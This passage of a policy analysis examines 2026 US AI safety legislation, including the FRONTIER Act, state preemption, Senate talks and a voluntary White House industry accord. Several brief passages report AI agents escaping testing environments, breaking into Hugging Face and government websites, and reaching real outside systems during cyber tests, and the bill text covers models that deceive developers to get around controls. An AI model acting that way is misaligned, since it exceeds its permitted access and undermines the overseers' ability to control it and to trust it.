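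The company would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The auditor would report to CAISI. Within 30 days of the audit, the company would send CAISI its own account of what it was fixing, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. The auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI if new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, and seven days to alert the US attorney general if a company's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

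The three-year ban on state laws about building models would not affect laws on the use of AI, generally applicable laws, or common-law claims such as negligence. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the safety reports and sue companies for breaking the federal rules. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

In a question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) sorted the affected state laws into two groups. It said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a frontier safety bill that state legislators had passed in May. The draft would "preempt" California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, the state's law on watermarks in AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state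 laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself makes no such distinction. States would lose the power to enforce both groups.

The draft would replace the state safety laws with federal versions, but the reports it requires from developers would not have to describe their training data, and CAISI's watermarking guidelines would be voluntary.

The draft's timing also favored the companies. States would lose their powers the day the draft became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. The audit rules would expire along with the bar on state laws, so audits would be required for only about two years unless Congress renewed the rules.

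### Objections to the draft

Many critics objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Days before Trahan released the draft, ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that some state lawmakers were also worried.

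The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants answered with a "hard no". They called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return".

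Haworth's charge goes too far, because the draft would preserve state laws on the use of AI and give the public federal audits of the largest developers. But her worry about child safety has some basis, since on Bullock's reading the ban could cover some chatbot laws.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported the audits but opposed the preemption. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said. The draft comes close to meeting that test for catastrophic risk but fails it for training data. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal staff to pursue violations, the rules would be "just words on paper." The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

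Preemption also threatened the draft's support in both parties in the House. The Congressional Progressive Caucus had opposed preemption in 2025, and Roll Call reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the plan. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter".

They could not easily toughen the federal rules to win over the critics. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally backed the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could expose trade secrets. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

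Trahan's office replied that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards belong at the federal level, where they would work better, and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), she and Obernolte argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. They also stressed that they had published a draft to collect criticism and revise the text.

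### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a revised bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The 74-page bill keeps the rules on frontier models and leaves out most of the rest. Houchin noted in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but said that Congress needed something it could pass.

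The bill divides developers into three tiers. The threshold for a frontier model is still 10^26 operations, but the higher tiers depend on spending as well as revenue, both counted over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
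| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; pass on summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed IVO judge whether its safety measures are adequate, at least every six months |

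Fewer companies would face the most demanding check under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft. Under the June draft, an IVO would have judged whether the safety measures of a company with $1 billion in annual revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over three years were adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company would be large but not very large, and its auditor would check only whether it had followed its own plan. A weak plan is easier to follow, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. A laboratory that spent billions but earned almost nothing would not need a plan.

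The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because the Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Congress would then have to pass a new law to cover it.

The reporting rules are mostly stricter than in the June draft. The deadline for reporting most incidents falls from 15 days to 72 hours, the same as New York's. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the sponsors removed the requirement to report any failure of a model's safety measures.

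The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce issue emergency orders to stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, after which the secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

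No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies as well as the public. In its commentary on the June draft, LawAI had criticized the use of legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give companies no due process. But a court could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional.

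Carson welcomed the power to halt a model but objected that the first release decision would stay with the developer, which has a strong incentive to find that the benefits outweigh the risk. His group also criticized the loss of the June draft's whistleblower section. Under the bill, any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, so ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. But the bill would not stop an employer from firing an employee who made such a report, whereas the June draft would have entitled that employee to reinstatement and double back pay.

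### The two preemption clauses

The June draft would have barred state laws about a stage in a model's life, its development. The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from placing obligations on AI developers in three subject areas:

- publishing information about catastrophic risks
- outside audits of how developers manage those risks
- reporting safety incidents to a government

On these subjects the bill sets a federal ceiling, which its sponsors call a uniform national standard. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, and set rules for their own agencies. They could also protect minors from harm caused by AI, an exception the June draft did not state explicitly.

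| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Displaced for three years | Displaced with no end date |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Displaced for three years | Probably stands |
| The Texas act and Colorado's new law | Disputed | Probably stand |
| A child-safety law that forces a chatbot company to retrain its model | Disputed | Stands |

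The new clause in the FRONTIER Act is narrower and easier to apply, because a judge would not have to decide where development ends. But it would be permanent, so states would have to persuade Congress to repeal it to regain their powers. The June draft's bar would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The federal duties would also be permanent, so the audits would not lapse after two years.

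ARI objected to the missing expiry date and to the delay before the federal rules began. States would lose their powers at once, but very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take a client. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Even if it met that deadline and issued a license the same day, a developer could go about 18 months after enactment without one. ARI expects the market for such auditors to take years to develop.

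ARI also feared that courts would apply the clause to laws that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The wording on incident reports supports that fear because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to catastrophic incidents or frontier models. If a state required makers of AI diagnostic tools to report errors that injured patients, a company could argue that the FRONTIER Act preempts the rule, even though its tool is far too small for the federal reporting duty to apply. If a court agreed, neither the state nor the Commerce Department would be entitled to a report under these rules.

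Another problem is that the clause bars only laws that impose "new" obligations. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they took effect in January 2026. But the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors were targeting. The clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, so California would probably lose. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by deleting "new."

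The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

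## September 2026: pressure on Congress and new state laws

In the four weeks before the White House signing, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that development should slow down. This news made AI safety an urgent subject in Congress, where the House had not yet voted on the FRONTIER Act. Three senators tried to agree on a bill that would trade new federal safety powers for preemption but could not finish it before the midterm elections, and California and Florida acted without waiting for them.

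### Four weeks of warnings

The alarm began in July, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

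In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its Claude models had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made other disclosures through the month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia.

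On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its systems from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but did not make a similar commitment. The promise of access is easier to check than a pledge to slow down, because nobody outside a laboratory knows how fast it would have gone without the pledge.

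OpenAI went further on 25 September and paused the training of its most capable models. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But on 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing, in order to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, the company's caution in late September was a change of course that it could reverse.

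Unusually, the AI industry itself was asking Congress for rules. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen that in his career (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation".

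The companies had their own reasons to want a federal law. OpenAI had argued in 2025 for a national standard that would override state laws, and a safety bill was now the most likely way to get one. Four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots had also filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A slowdown required by statute would be easier to defend than one the companies appeared to have agreed on among themselves.

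Trump rejected the warnings. He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Speaker Johnson said the next day that the companies could police themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

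Trump has a point about existing powers. A company whose software breaks into government computers may well face legal trouble under current law, but those powers mostly apply after the harm is done. LawAI had already said that the powers to stop a dangerous model beforehand were legally doubtful.

### The Senate draft

Senators had already been working on an AI bill. The new draft built on one that Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, joined Thune and Klobuchar in the talks. He had planned to hold a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess. He cancelled it to concentrate on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

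*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. LaCasse, describing that report, names Coxon's resignation as the main motive for the bill. Given the earlier history, the resignation more likely sped up the bill than caused it.

The senators published no text. Most of what is known about the draft comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke anonymously to Reuters and described terms that were still changing. Rozen (2026) set out the draft's three main parts on 11 September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

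One was a "duty of care" for the developers of the most capable models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

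A duty like this is stricter than California's SB 53. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can help someone design a dangerous virus, and its safety plan says only that it will "monitor the situation". Publishing such a vague plan may be enough to satisfy SB 53, as it has been for xAI. Under a duty of care, the government could say that merely monitoring was unreasonable. The reports leave open whether only the government could enforce the duty or whether people harmed by a model could also sue. This would matter a lot to developers, since a single disaster could produce thousands of claims.

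The government would also gain the power to block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Rozen's sources had not settled how much power the government would have. If the Commerce Department needed a judge's order, a company might be able to release its model while the judge was deciding. If the department could issue the order itself, the company would have to hold the model back while it sued. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act without a judge.

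The third part, preemption, would stop states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks" from AI models. One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, and Cruz similarly described the bill on X as a response to catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. These brief descriptions suggest that preemption would cover only a few severe dangers, making it much narrower than the moratorium Cruz had written in 2025. But the aides did not say how many risks it would cover or whether it would ever expire.

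### Federal powers in exchange for preemption

Republicans still needed at least seven votes from the other side to overcome a filibuster, and the draft offered each party something it could not get alone. Democrats who disliked preemption would get a federal government able to stop a dangerous model, while Republicans who disliked regulation would get one national rule for catastrophic risk and no further state laws on the subject.

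Judged only by the laws on the books in September, the trade looks good for the public. It would have replaced SB 53 with a duty of care and a power to block releases. SB 53 relies on disclosure and fines, and it gives California no power to stop a release.

The bargain looks worse if the federal government does not use its powers. The president can fire the commerce secretary, and he had just called the danger a hoax. If the secretary never demanded proof or blocked a model, the federal powers in the bill would go unused, while states would still be barred from filling the gap or passing tougher laws later. Anyone deciding whether to support the draft therefore had to guess how this and later administrations would use those powers.

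Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the federal standard might be too weak. She had given the three negotiators her views earlier but was not part of the talks in mid-September. According to Roll Call, she opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. In her view, a serious bill would have scientists at the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models could enable major cyberattacks or help build biological or nuclear weapons. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) took her public criticism as a sign of a "rocky road ahead", a day after reporting that the bill had momentum.

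According to Stan, the central dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, so she and Cantwell largely agreed on the principle. The Energy Department's national laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons, so they have staff who can judge whether a model's advice on such weapons would work. The Commerce Department has its own AI safety researchers at CAISI. Trahan, speaking of her House bill, preferred Commerce because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it". Testing for weapons knowledge probably needs some secrecy whichever department does it, and a bill could give each department part of the job.

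Cantwell published her own framework in October. It calls for mandatory standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Continuous testing could find problems that a check before release would miss because they appear only after a company updates a model or customers find new uses for it.

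Trump and Johnson had both supported preemption in 2025, but neither wanted Congress to impose new restrictions on AI companies, which Cantwell wanted to strengthen. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to draft its own rules first. Congress could then put some of those rules into law, though this approach would take longer.

Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl News report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. This account is second-hand and may not be accurate.

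Supporters of preemption wanted a federal law because it would override state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argued that a federal AI law has to be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. A federal law that only set minimum standards would not solve that problem, since companies would still have to follow every stricter state rule. Any change that won Cantwell's vote by leaving states free to go further would therefore have reduced support for the bill among those who favored preemption.

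### Why the time ran out

Even a finished bill would have had little time to pass before the election on 3 November. Rozen noted on 11 September that the Senate expected to be in Washington for three more weeks before then, and that the House had scheduled only one week of work. The senators would have had to introduce the bill, take it through the Commerce Committee and find 60 votes to end debate, and the House would have had to pass the same text. Opponents in the Senate can use up several days of floor time even when 60 senators want to proceed.

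By 15 September the Senate's Republican leaders were lowering expectations. Thune still called the draft the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, his deputy, did not expect a vote and pointed to other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed what Congress had yet to finish, including a budget, and asked the Associated Press, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment".

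The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window before the midterms "essentially shut". At the start of the Senate's last week in session, News From The States (2026), in *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

On 29 September, the day of the White House signing, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

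Cruz's explanation is more convincing than the calendar alone. Thune controls the Senate's schedule and was one of the three negotiators, so he could have made time for the bill if he and Klobuchar had settled it, but they had not. Trump's opposition also gave other Republicans little reason to take a difficult vote weeks before an election, since he might veto the bill.

### Other bills, from a kill switch to a ban

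Several members of Congress offered their own bills while the talks went on. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a company-controlled "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems. His bill would ensure that a company could turn off a dangerous system but would not require it to do so. He planned to ask for unanimous consent because he thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

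In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a kill switch for powerful frontier models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of human control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

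Two attempts to rush AI safety bills through the Senate failed that month because Republicans objected. One of the attempts was Warner's (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at the opposite end of the range from Kennedy's bill. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September. They use "superintelligence" in its usual sense of AI far more capable than people, not the administration's broader sense. The act would outlaw such systems and any with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

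The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. How far that is true depends on the list of precursor traits. The sponsors would have to define the traits narrowly to avoid banning products that people already use, but a company could then come very close to superintelligence before breaking the law.

The act had no realistic chance of passing, since Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed much milder rules. But concern about AI had spread well beyond Sanders's usual allies. On 15 September, he and Steve Bannon, who had campaigned against the 2025 moratorium from the right, appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Trahan also spoke there and said her own bill should "just be the start".

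### California and Florida act

Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI on 9 September. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations, which will assess the risks of new frontier models. LaCasse gives 1 January 2028 as the date. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from selling or carrying out the audits the law covers. Neither law requires developers to build in a kill switch, unlike a California bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

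These laws establish AI auditors before requiring much auditing, which is probably the right order. ARI had warned that a market for AI auditors would take years to develop, and a requirement to hire one has little effect if few qualified firms exist. But the dates are late for an industry that releases new models every few months, and Congress could pass a law creating a federal system before California's is running.

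On 10 September Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online. One of them, SB 1119, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child-safety audits. On 30 September, the day after the White House signing, he signed 13 more AI bills. They included SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying on AI alone to decide whether to discipline or fire workers.

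Florida instead asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. Florida's leaders are Republicans, so its action weakens the claim that state AI regulation is a project of Democratic states.

The Senate draft would have treated these measures very differently. The effects shown in the table are inferences from the Reuters reports and could turn out wrong once the senators publish a text.

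| State measure | What it does | Likely effect of the Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require risk plans and incident reports from frontier developers | Displaced, at least for the risks on the federal list |
| SB 813 | Has the state designate organizations to assess frontier models | Partly displaced, perhaps |
| AB 1405 | Registers AI auditors | Mostly stands |
| SB 1119 | Sets child-safety rules for companion chatbots | Stands |
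| SB 947 | Forbids firing or disciplining workers by AI alone | Stands |
| Florida's case | Seeks a court order limiting OpenAI's development of new models | Uncertain |

SB 947 is the clearest case. It regulates employers, and losing a job because of a faulty algorithm is nothing like suffering a biological attack. The 2025 moratorium would probably have blocked it, since the House-passed version covered "automated decision systems", and software that scores employees for dismissal fits that definition. Senators who remembered the 2025 fight would have needed to see the new text to know how much narrower it was.

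It is harder to tell whether federal law would preempt SB 813, because the bill covers the same models as the Senate draft, and possibly the same risks, but mainly directs a state agency. If the federal law stopped states only from imposing duties on developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, California could still designate evaluators, and companies could hire them voluntarily. If it displaced every state law about catastrophic AI risk, the evaluators would lose their role in assessing that risk. The same question arises for AB 1405 only where an audit concerns catastrophic risk.

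The answer for Florida would depend on the legal basis of its case. If the state relies on a general law, such as one against unfair business practices, it could argue that Congress had overridden only laws written for AI. OpenAI could reply that a court order halting its models would make a decision Congress had given to the federal government. The carmaker in *Geier* won with a similar argument against state-law claims, and OpenAI's would be stronger if the commerce secretary had already examined the model and allowed its release.

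## What the White House accord says and what it leaves to lawmakers

The Senate talks had produced no bill by 29 September 2026, but that day six AI companies promised in writing to set up safety controls and have outsiders audit them. The accord partly overlaps with the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53, but it creates no new legal duties and does not settle whether Congress or the states should make the rules if the companies' own efforts fall short.

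### Who signed, and what they promised

Trump posted the accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on his social media platform, Truth Social. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

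*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that more than a dozen chief executives had met Trump that day. Companies that did not sign have promised nothing, whereas a statute would cover every developer above its threshold. It is also unclear how much Nvidia has promised, because the commitments are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia mainly sells the chips that other companies use to do so.

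Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) includes a long extract from the accord. The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and commit to "four layers of controls and audits". Mascellino reports that they also promised to meet regularly.

| Commitment | Who carries it out | Who checks it |
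|---|---|---|
| Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | The company's own staff | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | An internal team | The board committee |
| Assess independently whether the controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator | The board committee, which receives the findings |
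| Oversee the controls and audits | An independent committee of the company's board | Nobody named |
| Meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices | The companies together | Nobody named |

Neither the extract nor Mascellino's summary mentions a deadline, a penalty or how often audits must take place. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Before Trump released the text, Speaker Johnson had mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short.

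The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to block 60 percent of requests for help with making a dangerous virus, and the auditor finds that it does, the control is working as intended even though four in ten requests get through. The auditor would need a separate standard to say that 60 percent is too low.

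Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but federal law sets rules for those auditors' independence, and an oversight board created by Congress inspects the larger audit firms. There are no equivalent federal rules or inspections for AI auditors. The board committee may also be more independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

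Still, the accord goes further than SB 53 in calling for an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, neither of which California requires. The promise to monitor models during training is also useful because a model can do harm before its release. Several of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, and the clause on hacking seems to be a response to them.

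### The sentence about future laws

The signatories also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into "laws or regulations", but that they were committing to them regardless. Trump had dismissed calls for guardrails two weeks earlier, so the statement is a concession, but a small one because it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the reference vague and reads it as leaving room for a tougher federal regime. The reported wording doesn't limit the reference to federal law, and it supports neither side's view of preemption. A California legislator could put the same commitments in a state bill and remind the companies that they had already accepted them. The companies could reply that they had meant a single national law.

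The sentence also refers to codifying "these steps", which do not include the power the senators had discussed to block a model. Lawmakers who wanted an enforceable version would have to settle many details that the signatories left open, and the FRONTIER Act shows how they could settle some of them.

| Question | Accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | "Frontier" models, with no threshold reported | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
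| How often do outsiders check the company? | No schedule reported | Every year for large developers; at least every six months for very large ones |
| Does the government approve the auditors? | No | Yes, for very large developers |
| Does anyone outside the company judge whether its safety measures are adequate? | Not required | Yes, for very large developers |
| Can the government stop a model? | No new power | Yes, by emergency order |
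| What happens to state laws? | They stand | Displaced on three subjects |

Neither the extract nor Mascellino's summary mentions Congress, the states or preemption. A voluntary pledge cannot void a state law, so the signatories still have to obey SB 53. If an auditor working under the accord found that the theft of a model's weights had led to an injury, the accord would require only a report to the board committee, but the developer would still have to tell California within 15 days.

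### The executive order on "super intelligence"

Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the same day. Robles (2026) covered the order and the accord together in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, but the order is about vocabulary and does not put the companies' promises into effect.

Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives are exempt, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In his Truth Social poll, 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to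 Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence." The federal definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set. Agencies may now have to use the new term even for ordinary spam filters, which probably meet this definition.

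The order sets which words federal agencies use. It does not affect state law, and states can still call their laws AI laws. Trump gave the instructions to sue states and withhold their funding in his December 2025 order.

In one provision, however, Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send Congress a proposed definition and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. The House used the existing definition in its 2025 moratorium. A future ban that relied on the statutory definition would cover fewer state laws if Congress narrowed it to the most capable systems, and more if Congress broadened it.

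### What "morally binding" can mean in law

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", a phrase with no settled legal effect. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the parties meant to be legally bound and each gave something in exchange. Trump's wording suggests that the signatories did not mean to be, and the government does not appear to have promised the companies anything in return. A court would therefore be unlikely to order a company to hire an auditor just because its chief executive had signed the accord.

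A company that broke its promise could still face a lawsuit for deceiving the public, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC has often used this law against companies that broke their own privacy promises, including Facebook in 2011.

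The case would be strongest if a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had not hired one. Zuckerberg may have made it easier to show that such a claim is material. He told reporters that the companies wanted to give their customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

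Other parts of the accord would be harder to enforce this way. The companies promised "robust" controls, and a court may find that word too vague to be true or false. The missing deadlines are another problem, because a company that still had no auditor after a year could say it was looking for one.

Even if the FTC won, it generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It could get an order against further deception and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. But the FTC is unlikely to bring such a case while Trump is president, because he wants the companies to police themselves. In July 2026 it was using its authority over deception to argue against state AI laws.

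State attorneys general are more likely to sue. States have their own laws against deceptive business practices, and some allow penalties for a first violation. California's maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large for a chatbot with millions of subscribers, depending on how a court counted violations. The FRONTIER Act would leave these laws in place because they apply to every industry. The accord may have given states a new basis for suing AI companies, although its purpose was to show that the industry could regulate itself.

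The accord could also become evidence in other lawsuits. When a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it can consider the industry's usual safety practices. Someone harmed by a model could argue that its developer had failed to do what the leading companies had all agreed was necessary. Shareholders might use the audit reports too, because Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets them sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. Such suits rarely succeed, but a director who had received an auditor's report could hardly deny knowing about the problem.

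The promise to meet regularly carries a different legal risk. Competitors may usually agree on safety standards, but an agreement to delay products could violate antitrust law, and four chatbot subscribers were already suing over an alleged coordinated slowdown. Trump's signature on the accord would not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that federal officials' approval did not excuse oil companies' price-fixing, because Congress had not authorized it. Congress could pass an exemption for cooperation on AI safety.

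### Wheeler's criticism and the administration's answer

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, criticized the accord in an October commentary for the Brookings Institution think tank, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026). He argues that AI developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

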